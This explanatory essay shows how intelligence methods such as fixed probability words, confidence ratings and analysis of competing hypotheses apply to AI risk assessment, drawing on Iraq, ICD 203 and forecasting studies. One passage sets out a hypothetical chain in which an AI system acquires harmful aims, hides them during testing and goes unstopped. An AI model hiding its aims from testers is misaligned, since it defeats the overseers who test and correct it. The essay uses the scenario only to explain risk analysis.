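# Intelligence analysis methods in AI risk assessment

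## What intelligence tradecraft is and how it reached AI risk work

Intelligence analysts judge what foreign governments, armed groups and other secretive subjects are doing or may do next, using evidence that is incomplete and sometimes planted. Analytic tradecraft is the set of rules they use to form, test and word those judgments. Some rules specify which words to use for which probabilities. Others cover how to compare rival explanations of the same evidence, list in advance the signs of an approaching attack, or describe an opponent's aims and resources. Since about 2019, people who trained in Western intelligence agencies, or whose research those agencies funded, have applied such methods to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

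Intelligence tradecraft is appealing because officials who deal with AI have to act before they have conclusive evidence, on the advice of specialists who disagree. But intelligence agencies wrote their rules in response to their own particular failures, and those failures help explain what the rules can contribute to AI risk assessment.

### Why the agencies wrote rules down

The American rules go back to Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who joined a wartime intelligence service in 1941 and later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates until he retired in 1967. His office produced National Intelligence Estimates, which give the joint view of US intelligence agencies. *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) sets out Kent's doctrine that analysts should state their working assumptions and challenge them, distrust quick agreement within a team, avoid judgments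 that no event could prove wrong, and review their mistakes.

A 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for, he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, far higher than the official had supposed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). He proposed tying a few words to stated ranges of probability, but some colleagues resisted and others laughed. According to a later CIA note to Kent's essay, his efforts to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail".

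Richards Heuer had spent 24 years on the CIA's operations side before he took up the problem. He had read the files on Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer whose defection split the agency between those who believed Moscow had sent him to deceive the Americans and those who believed he was genuine. Heuer at first found the case for deception persuasive, and later the case that Nosenko was genuine, according to the CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)* (2018). He decided that both sides had argued like lawyers, choosing evidence to suit a verdict. In response, he developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst uses a table to compare the evidence with several hypotheses and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

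Heuer collected his work on bias in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). According to Novel Investor's reading notes on the book, he argues that people handle uncertainty badly, that warning them about a bias does little to remove it, and that a procedure can partly offset it. If warnings do little, analysts have a reason to prefer structured analytic techniques to advice to keep an open mind. These techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that expose and correct an analyst's reasoning.

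None of this prevented the failure over Iraq. In October 2002 the US agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, held biological weapons and was again making chemical ones. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and no substantial stockpiles. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq calls the analysts' starting hypothesis reasonable, since Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before and had hidden whole programmes from inspectors. Over time, though, the analysts came to presume the hypothesis was true and began to demand proof that the weapons did not exist.

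Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes show the effect. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Most agencies still concluded that the tubes were for uranium centrifuges and treated the rocket explanation as a cover story, so they counted evidence against their theory as support for it. Almost all the information on mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The commission blamed limited intelligence collection and poor tradecraft, and it also faulted the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It found no sign that political pressure had altered the assessments.

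By then Congress had already changed the law with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which followed both the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq failure. The act called for reviews of finished analysis against set criteria, which are reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 4031a*. Reviewers were to check whether a product described how reliable its sources were, expressed its uncertainty properly, distinguished evidence from assumptions and, where appropriate, included alternative analyses. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) put these criteria into a directive, ICD 203. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the directive was first issued in 2007, revised in January 2015 and reapproved in June 2023.

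The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), contains nine tradecraft standards. They cover sourcing, uncertainty, the separation of evidence from assumption, alternative hypotheses, relevance to the customer, argument, consistency with earlier judgments, accuracy, and graphics. The uncertainty standard revives Kent's idea by requiring analysts to use a seven-step scale of probability words.

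It is hard to say how much the reform improved analysis. Thomas Fingar, who led it from 2005 to 2008, wrote in *From Mandate to Results* (2024) that most of the requirements repackaged what analysts across the agencies already did. He thought the products had become better and more useful, and he recalled President Bush telling him that he had restored the president's confidence in them. Bush's remark is evidence of trust, but Fingar did not compare accuracy before and after the reform. Kent's own record is another reason for caution. His office failed to foresee that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962. Davis reported that Kent remained convinced the analysts had applied his standards diligently and still reached the wrong answer.

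### How the methods travelled

ICD 203 binds US intelligence agencies. A think tank or an AI company that follows it does so by choice, perhaps because it has hired someone who used the methods or because someone there has read the manuals. Agencies also pay outside researchers, whose results anyone can then use.

Jason Matheny's career is a well-documented case of a person carrying methods from one institution to another. He joined IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, as a programme manager and became its director in 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jason Matheny*. He was then the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He also led White House policy on technology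 and national security before taking over RAND, a large policy research organisation, in July 2022, according to his biography for the U.S. Congress (2023). His first priorities at RAND included the competitiveness of democracies and preventing technological disaster, according to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022).

Matheny described how he worked at IARPA in Statecraft's interview *How to Predict the Future*. He preferred to test rival forecasting methods against each other on real events rather than choose one beforehand. He also helped add questions to the standard list IARPA put to anyone proposing a research programme. The questions covered how long a major rival or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret having developed it if someone stole it, and how a foreign intelligence service might misread the programme.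 He thought it prudent to assume at least a 10 percent chance of theft, even for a highly classified technology.

Analysts can easily ask the same questions about an advanced AI model. Most of the questions assume an opponent, though the one about misreading also covers how a government's own research could provoke the danger it fears.

By June 2023, Matheny, who had championed forecasting tournaments inside the intelligence community, was emphasizing a different approach. In an interview at RAND for Schneider and Hauser (2023), *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*, he contrasted his earlier work on precise forecasts with what RAND calls decision-making under deep uncertainty, which looks for policies that hold up across many possible futures when nobody can put a reliable probability on any of them. He gave the timing of new AI capabilities as an example because experts disagree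 about it, which suggests he did not expect precise forecasts to be available for that part of AI risk. He thought some measures were worth taking regardless, including safety testing and better laboratory security.

A career in intelligence shows only that someone could have brought its methods to AI risk work. A former officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, who joins the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, might bring strict sourcing habits or mainly knowledge of computer networks. The same is true of a former intelligence analyst on an AI company's threat-intelligence team, which looks for people who abuse the company's products. Better evidence is the presence of the methods in the work itself, such as fixed probability words, a confidence rating given separately from the probability, or a table of hypotheses.

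People can learn tradecraft by reading about it, without changing jobs. ODNI publishes its directive, and the CIA offers Heuer's book as a free download. Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) compared how US agencies, private firms, universities and allied governments apply the ICD 203 standards. However, the written standards are only part of the system. Fingar paired them with joint training for new analysts and regular evaluation of each agency's products, and an outside organisation that adopts the vocabulary may have neither.

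Crowd forecasting is an intelligence method mostly because an intelligence agency paid to develop it. IARPA funded forecasting tournaments, in which it scored large numbers of people on their predictions of world events. The idea owed much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Matheny told Statecraft that he took up the subject after reading Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. Thousands of US analysts used crowd forecasting tools between about 2009 and 2019, but at the time of the interview Matheny knew of no such effort still running in the American agencies. Britain had one, called Cosmic Bazaar.

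### Misuse, accident and social harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a person, group or state to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or in the design of a pathogen. Of the kinds of AI risk, it is the closest to intelligence agencies' traditional work, because it involves an actor with aims, resources and secrets. An analyst can ask how much uplift the AI system gives the actor, meaning how much it raises the chance of success or lowers the cost.

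Accident and loss of control cover harm that no human intended. A system may fail at a task people depend on, or AI systems may act outside anyone's effective direction so that nobody can readily stop them. There may be no hostile human intent to uncover, and the questions concern engineering, testing and the conduct of the organisations that build and run the systems.

Wider social harm arises from ordinary and often lawful use of AI across a society. Examples include lost jobs, unfair decisions about credit or benefits, and declining trust in what people read. Such harm tends to build up gradually, and analysts may struggle to say who caused it or when it happened.

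Misuse and accident can overlap. Matheny gave Schneider and Hauser the example of Sverdlovsk, where anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons facility in 1979. A hostile programme had made the anthrax, and an accident released it. He also listed four scenarios on which AI researchers disagree: cyberweapons, bioweapons, disinformation and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The first three are chiefly forms of misuse. He was talking about extinction, so the absence of unemployment from his list proves little, but the emphasis on misuse is relevant to a later dispute over whether intelligence methods narrow attention to hostile actors.

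### Four tests of a better estimate

The most obvious test of a method is whether people who use it make more accurate judgments than people who do not. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10 percent chance, about ten of them should happen.

ODNI counts shared understanding between writer and reader as part of accuracy, because the customer should receive the message the analyst intended. Separating the two is more useful for AI risk, because researchers can measure understanding immediately by asking readers what number they took from a sentence. The Yugoslav estimate failed this test within days, long before anyone knew whether an attack would come.

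A method can also lay out reasoning so that others can check it. ICD 203 directs analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on, explain what follows if it is false, and name the signs that would change their minds. In the Iraq case, analysts would have had to write that the centrifuge theory depended on Iraq's skill at concealment and say what finding about the tubes would count against it. Reasoning laid out this way can still be wrong, but an outsider can find the error without waiting to see what happens.

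The remaining test is coverage, or whether the work addresses the risks that matter. The directive partly ensures this by requiring analysts to examine alternatives, especially when an unlikely event could have a large effect. But it also ties their work to issues relevant to the customers of US intelligence. An agency could meet all nine standards in a series of excellent papers on foreign misuse of AI and never examine an accident at a domestic company. Someone has to compare the list of subjects with the full range of harms, because the quality of individual papers doesn't show which risks are missing.

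### Why outcomes rarely settle the matter

Most estimates of AI catastrophe cannot be tested for accuracy, partly for practical reasons. An estimate may run to the end of the century, long after the decisions it should inform. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to score the estimate. A warning may also prompt safeguards that prevent the event, making a useful forecast look wrong. Terms such as "loss of control" need an agreed definition before anyone can say whether the event has happened.

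Low probability estimates are also hard to test against outcomes. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of a catastrophe by some date at 5 percent and another at 0.5 percent, a tenfold disagreement that could justify very different policies. The date passes and nothing happens. The first analyst gave that outcome a 95 percent chance and the second 99.5 percent, so the evidence favours the second by only about 1.05 to 1. It would take about 65 independent cases like this, all without a catastrophe, to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, and there are not that many independent trials of advanced AI to observe.

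Kent's colleagues were better placed because they could compare their estimates of the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia with what happened. No attack came in 1951, which was four times as likely under one member's estimate of 20 percent as under another's of 80 percent. But that single outcome could not show that 80 percent was an unreasonable judgment on the evidence available in March.

Kent distinguished facts that an analyst has not established from matters that may be unknowable. An analyst may be unsure whether an airfield in a photograph is military, but there is a fact to be found. Whether its owners will lengthen the runway may be unknowable, because they may not have decided. Questions about AI can be sorted in the same way. Researchers can run an experiment to test whether a given model helps a novice make a pathogen, but whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 depends partly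 on choices that governments and companies have yet to make. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions with clear answers, but a good record there is only indirect evidence of their skill on rare and distant events.

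## Standard words for probability and confidence

Estimative language, the fixed probability words that Kent proposed, is the easiest of the intelligence methods to copy, since a writer needs only a table of terms and the discipline to keep to it. American analysts use the terms in ODNI's directive ICD 203, and British analysts use the yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who leads the profession across government. The table shows the two scales side by side, with the British one as given in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

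| US terms (ICD 203) | US range | British term (PHIA) | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
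| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

Neighbouring US bands share an endpoint, so an analyst could call a 20 percent chance either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British bands have six gaps between them of about five points each, or 30 points in total. An analyst who puts an event at 7 percent has to round down to "remote chance" or up to "highly unlikely", and one who thinks the odds are exactly even has no word for it. But the gaps ensure that neighbouring words never stand for nearly the same probability.

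The same estimate can also sound different in the two countries. At 42 percent, an American analyst would write "unlikely" and a British analyst would write "a realistic possibility".

Under the directive, analysts should use one set of synonyms, and those who mix sets must note that the terms mean the same thing. PHIA's common analytical standards let British analysts use other probability wording if they explain it. The UK Government expects the yardstick to discourage sentences that only hint at a judgment, such as a statement that Y might follow if X happened.

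### Why confidence has its own rating

A reader cannot tell from a probability alone how much the analyst knows. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, note that most people would put the chance of a fair coin landing heads at 50 percent and have high confidence in that figure. An analyst with almost no information about a foreign laboratory might also say there is a 50 percent chance that it is training a dangerous AI model. One good report could move that estimate to 90 percent, but no report would change the odds on the coin. An official who has time to wait for more evidence needs to know how much information the estimate is based on.

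British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. They consider how good the information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then briefly explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. The US directive lists similar grounds, including the quantity and quality of sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. It also forbids writers from putting a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two.

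US agencies have blurred the distinction between probability and confidence. Their January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election came with a list of 14 probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". A reader cannot tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable or only less well supported.

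However, probability and confidence are not fully independent. In a fictional example from the National Intelligence University (NIU), an analyst can reasonably write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain while reporting low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

A claim that an AI disaster is extremely improbable also needs strong evidence, because it expresses near-certainty that the disaster will not happen. Suppose a safety argument implies a 0.001 percent chance of disaster, but an analyst thinks there is one chance in ten that the argument is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability is then about 0.1 percent, a hundred times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.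 An analyst with low confidence in a tiny estimate should usually raise it as well as attach a warning.

### What readers take from the words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30 percent chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman and colleagues, the report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. A published scale should prevent such misunderstandings, but only if readers consult it.

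Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested how people interpret standard probability words. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and showed each person eight sentences from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence's author meant.

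The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. The first group saw only the words, the second could click a link to the ICD 203 table, the third could hover over the phrase to see its range, and the fourth read the range in brackets directly after the phrase.

The main measure was the overlap between a reader's range and the official one, as a share of all the values covered by either range. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20 percent, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of about 53 percent.

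| What readers saw | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Just under half of the people with the link opened it, and those who did consulted it for an average of two sentences out of eight. Even among people who used the link or the mouse-over at least once, overlap reached only 44 and 49 percent, respectively. Repeating the numbers where the words appear therefore improves shared understanding much more than printing a scale at the front of a report.

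The overlap measure somewhat understates how well readers did, because a narrow answer scores low even when it is right. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 70 percent is well inside the official band but scores only 40 percent. The last column of the table uses a more lenient measure, but even by that measure, readers who saw only the words placed about two in five of their best estimates outside the official range.

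People disagreed more about the negative phrases than the positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". When Wintle and colleagues asked about the words without context, people gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the scale does and "almost certainly" a lower one. AI risk assessment is especially prone to these errors because warnings about rare disasters rely heavily on negative and extreme phrases.

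Earlier experiments by Budescu and colleagues, which Wintle and colleagues review, used sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Average overlap rose from 18.5 percent with a linked table to 33.6 percent with bracketed ranges. The IPCC's scale may cause some of the confusion, because "likely" (above 66 percent) includes "very likely" (above 90 percent). But readers' interpretations also varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates for intelligence sentences, though they did not ask about views on foreign policy. People with strong opinions about AI may likewise interpret its risk assessments in line with those opinions.

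Analysts have trouble with official scales too. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, studied how a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts used probability phrases, and checked the results with a British group. The analysts' meanings did not match the official ones, so Ho and colleagues built a scale from the meanings people already give the words. Wintle and colleagues did the same with their larger sample of the public and found a closer match to ICD 203. The size of the mismatch is therefore uncertain.

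Probability words can also imply advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, and that numbers did the reverse. An official who reads that an AI-enabled attack is "unlikely" may conclude that no action is needed, although under ICD 203 the word can mean a 40 percent chance.

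### How much accuracy the words cost

Even a reader who understands "likely" perfectly learns only that the probability is between 55 and 80 percent. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss from this imprecision using data from the Good Judgment Project, a team in IARPA's forecasting tournaments. The data contained 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world events between 2011 and 2015.

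The researchers first calculated each group's Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Then they replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its verbal band and recalculated the score. Forecasts of 58 percent and 79 percent, for example, both became 67.5 percent, the midpoint of "likely". The table shows the average increase in error for all forecasters and for superforecasters, the top 2 percent of performers each year.

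| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, as with confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, as with "we assess" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

Most people lose very little accuracy by using the ICD 203 scale. It does better than seven equal bands because its end bands are narrow, and forecasters often have good reason to be nearly certain. The losses are heavy when a phrase such as "high confidence" or "we assess" is used in place of a probability, as in the 2017 election report. Superforecasters lose more under every scheme because their finer distinctions contain more information. Their loss under ICD 203 was 6.1 percent, but a few questions account for much of that, and the median was 1.7 percent.

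The contrast is clearest for small probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into seven equal bands, superforecasters' error on forecasts of 14 percent or less rose by 86 percent on average. For forecasters as a whole, error in that range rose by an average of 3.4 percent, and the median score improved slightly. The difference between 2 and 8 percent may deserve attention when a good forecaster chooses between them, but for many other people it is partly noise.

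People seem able to improve at making such distinctions. Forecasters who had an hour of training in probability could use more bands reliably, as could those who worked in teams. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting accuracy.

All the participants forecast in numbers, so the study estimates the effect of rounding and does not compare numerical forecasters with verbal ones. The forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average. Superforecasters could reliably use about 11 bands across the whole scale, far too few to show that anyone can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

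### A fixed scale applied to AI

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, has used the PHIA yardstick in two public assessments of AI. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024. According to the NCSC's announcement, its main judgment was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed in May 2025.

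The 2025 assessment uses terms from most of the yardstick. Skilled attackers will "highly likely" (about 80 to 90 percent) be using AI automation to avoid detection and operate at scale by 2027. There is a "realistic possibility" (40 to just under 50 percent) that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag or stay as they are. Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are "unlikely" up to 2027, and there is only a "remote chance" that everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by then.

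The NCSC judged fully automated attacks "unlikely", which on the yardstick means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three. That is high enough to justify preparing for them, but an official without the yardstick might think "unlikely" meant the problem could be ignored.

The scale does not make the predicted events precise, though. Five of the seven probability statements in the key judgments use "almost certainly", and some of those would be very hard to prove wrong, such as the judgment that insufficient cyber security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. Kent's rule against judgments that no event could disprove applies here. The judgment on fully automated attacks is much more useful, but scoring it would require deciding what counts as "advanced" and whether "to 2027" includes that year.

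The assessment is also inconsistent on a smaller point. In its key judgments, it states that there will "almost certainly" be a digital divide that makes cyber security at scale more important, but a heading in the main text describes AI as only "likely" to make it more important. On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means at least 95 percent and "likely" means 55 to 75 percent. The published assessment also gives no confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell which judgments rest on classified reporting and which rest mostly on reasoning about where the technology is going.

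### How developers word their risks

AI developers tend to use looser language. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for its model Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The labels show that Anthropic considered the newer model riskier, but not by how much. They would fit a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent or from 2 to 4 percent.

"Risk" is also harder to interpret than "probability", because it usually combines the chance of an event with the damage it would do. A low risk might be a small chance of catastrophe or a large chance of something minor. An analyst following ICD 203 would have to name the event, give its likelihood in one of the standard terms, and separately explain the confidence behind it.

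The phrase "cannot rule out" does not indicate how likely something is, because someone who uses it may think the chance is 2 percent or 70 percent. In August 2026, as Reuters reported, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical in cyber capability, the top level in the company's own framework for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September it assigned Astra that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). An outsider cannot tell from the August wording whether OpenAI changed its mind over those weeks or had expected the result all along.

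"Cannot rule out" makes sense as a reason to act. If a company's rule is to tighten security whenever it cannot exclude a dangerous capability, it does not need to settle on a probability first, and waiting for a precise figure could be reckless. But governments and customers have their own decisions to make. A government deciding how quickly to prepare its power companies for AI-enabled attacks would want to know whether the phrase meant a remote chance or a realistic possibility.

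### Several steps, several routes

Even well-defined words can mislead when a reader combines them. For example, an argument might have five steps: a company builds a highly capable system, the system acquires harmful aims, it conceals them during testing, the company deploys it widely, and nobody stops it in time. If an analyst calls each step "likely" given the ones before it, the conclusion may seem likely too, even when it is not.

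Under ICD 203 each step has a probability between 55 and 80 percent. If the steps are independent, the probability of all five is the product:

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05 and 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33

The conclusion therefore has a 5 to 33 percent chance of being true, which is "very unlikely" or "unlikely" on the directive's scale. Using the midpoint of the band for every step gives 14 percent. On the British scale, where "likely" stops at about 75 percent, the top of the range falls to about 24 percent.

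The result of this calculation depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. If the 55 to 80 percent figures describe each step on its own, and all five steps depend on a common cause such as a race between companies, they may tend to occur together. In the extreme case, either all five occur or none do, and the probability of the whole chain equals that of a single step, up to 80 percent. An analyst who gives a probability for each step should therefore also say whether it assumes that the earlier steps have occurred.

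Combining probability words can make a danger look too small as well as too large. If a disaster could happen in five independent ways, each "unlikely" (20 to 45 percent), the chance that at least one occurs is between 67 and 95 percent. A report that calls each one unlikely could therefore leave readers reassured about an outcome that is more likely than not.

### Probabilities that fall off the scale

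The lowest band in ICD 203 is 1 to 5 percent, so the standard has no term for a probability of 0.1 percent or 0.001 percent. The British term "remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to 5 percent, so it applies to both, even though the first is a hundred times the second. Some forecasters put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1 percent, and neither scale can show how much their estimates differ.

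For most intelligence questions, the difference between very small probabilities hardly matters. Few officials would treat a 0.1 percent chance of a border clash differently from a 0.001 percent chance. But for a disaster that could kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths is a million at 0.1 percent and ten thousand at 0.001 percent, and that difference could determine how much a government should spend on prevention.

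A probability word in an AI assessment also means little without a date, because the probability depends on the period covered. An event with a 0.1 percent chance each year falls below the US scale, but if the annual chance stays the same, the chance of it happening at least once in 75 years is about 7 percent, which is "very unlikely" on that scale.

British risk planners already work with much smaller probabilities for other purposes. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally qualifies for the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's register of serious risks, if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. This threshold of 0.001 percent is thousands of times smaller than the top of the "remote chance" band.

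### Numbers, finer scales and false precision

The best-tested improvement is to print numbers beside the words. A Canadian intelligence unit did this from 2004 to 2011, adding a score out of ten after each phrase, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that staff resisted at first because the figures might look like the result of a calculation. The staff got used to the numbers, and the head of the trial thought they made people pay more attention to the judgments. He was assessing his own reform, but the experiments on bracketed ranges support his account.

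A finer scale for rare events is a less certain improvement. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for very narrow bands at the ends of the scale, perhaps 0 to 1 percent. They also warn that readers may struggle to remember more than seven categories, and their participants already read "almost no chance" as more probable than the scale intends. Readers would probably overestimate a new phrase for 1 in 10,000 too. Using words down to about 1 percent and numerical odds below that would be simpler.

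Some practitioners think even seven words are too many. A writer in The Cipher Brief calls the ICD 203 scale restrictive and cumbersome, and argues that much of the best analysis reaches officials in a quick email or phone call. He says analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the scale, by which he means less than 30 percent of the time. In ICD 203, "very unlikely" ends at 20 percent and "unlikely" at 45, so neither term matches his meaning. He has a point about phone calls, but he felt the need to add a number to make his own phrase clear.

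The most common objection to numbers is that they imply false precision. The UK Government says its analysts use words because most intelligence judgments are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent could look more exact than it is. Barbara Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, accepted in an email to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the concern "can be real". But she wrote that in geopolitical forecasting, replacing numbers with words or with too few categories made forecasts less accurate and discarded the beliefs of the best forecasters. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

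That evidence is strong for questions that resolve within months, because researchers could check the more precise estimates against what happened. Nobody has checked whether an estimate of 0.3 percent for an AI catastrophe this century contains more information than "below 1 percent". The objection to precise digits is therefore stronger in AI risk than in the tournaments. It is a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether, since "very low" hides the same uncertainty and also hides how much two experts disagree.

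A developer can use a wide range to state a probability explicitly without claiming to know it exactly. For example, it might put the chance of a specific accident by the end of 2028 at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. In a separate sentence, it could add that its confidence is low because its tests cover only a few of the ways people will use the model.

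## Structured techniques for testing hypotheses and assumptions

An analyst's probability and confidence rating do not show how the analyst arrived at them or which other explanations the analyst rejected. Structured analytic techniques require analysts to write those steps down. Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is among the best known, but most of the several experiments testing it found little or no benefit.

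### How ACH works

Heuer divides the method into eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. In outline, an analyst has to:

1. List the hypotheses that could answer the question. They should exclude one another and, ideally, cover every possibility.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, then go along each row and rate how consistent the item is with each hypothesis.
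4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings and provisionally favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.
6. Check whether the result would change if a few critical items were wrong or meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would strengthen or weaken them.

Working along the rows makes the analyst ask whether a piece of evidence also fits the rival explanations. Iraq's aluminium tubes, for example, fitted the explanation that they were for rockets.

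Analysts usually rate each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), but the score in step 5 includes only the negative ratings. Suppose five reports bear on whether a company has secretly trained a powerful AI model. Analysts rate them 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for the hypothesis that it has, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for the hypothesis that it has not. ACH ranks the second hypothesis higher, by −1 to −2, even though four of the five reports strongly support the first.

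Ignoring supporting evidence guards against the common mistake of collecting evidence for a favourite theory without noticing that it fits rival theories just as well. The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. But most intelligence hypotheses concern a particular case, such as what one company has done, and a single report can rarely disprove them.

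### What the score leaves out

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes account of support as well as contradiction. For two hypotheses it can be written as:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of the first hypothesis divided by the probability of the second, before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, so ACH is right to remove it in step 4.

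The ACH score has no good equivalent of the likelihood ratio. If one item of evidence is 100 times as probable under hypothesis A as under B, and three independent items are each twice as probable under B as under A, together they favour A by 100 ÷ (2 × 2 × 2), or 12.5 to 1. An ACH user might reasonably give B one rating of −2 and A three ratings of −1, and would then favour B because it scores −2 to A's −3.

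The score also does not include prior odds. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, gave British analysts a problem that shows the effect of this omission. A captured man belongs to one of four fictional tribes, and the analysts know each tribe's share of the population. They also know twelve facts about him, such as which languages he speaks, and how common each trait is in each tribe. The middle column of the table gives the correct answer under Bayes' rule, if the twelve facts are independent. The last column gives the approximate answer for someone who uses the twelve facts perfectly but ignores the tribes' sizes.

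| Tribe | Share of population | Probability given the facts | Probability if tribe sizes are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | about 35% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | about 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | about 34% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | about 15% |

The facts fit the Acanda and the Conda almost equally well, but there are six times as many Conda. An analyst who ignores this difference in numbers will estimate the probability that the man is Acanda at more than four times its correct value.

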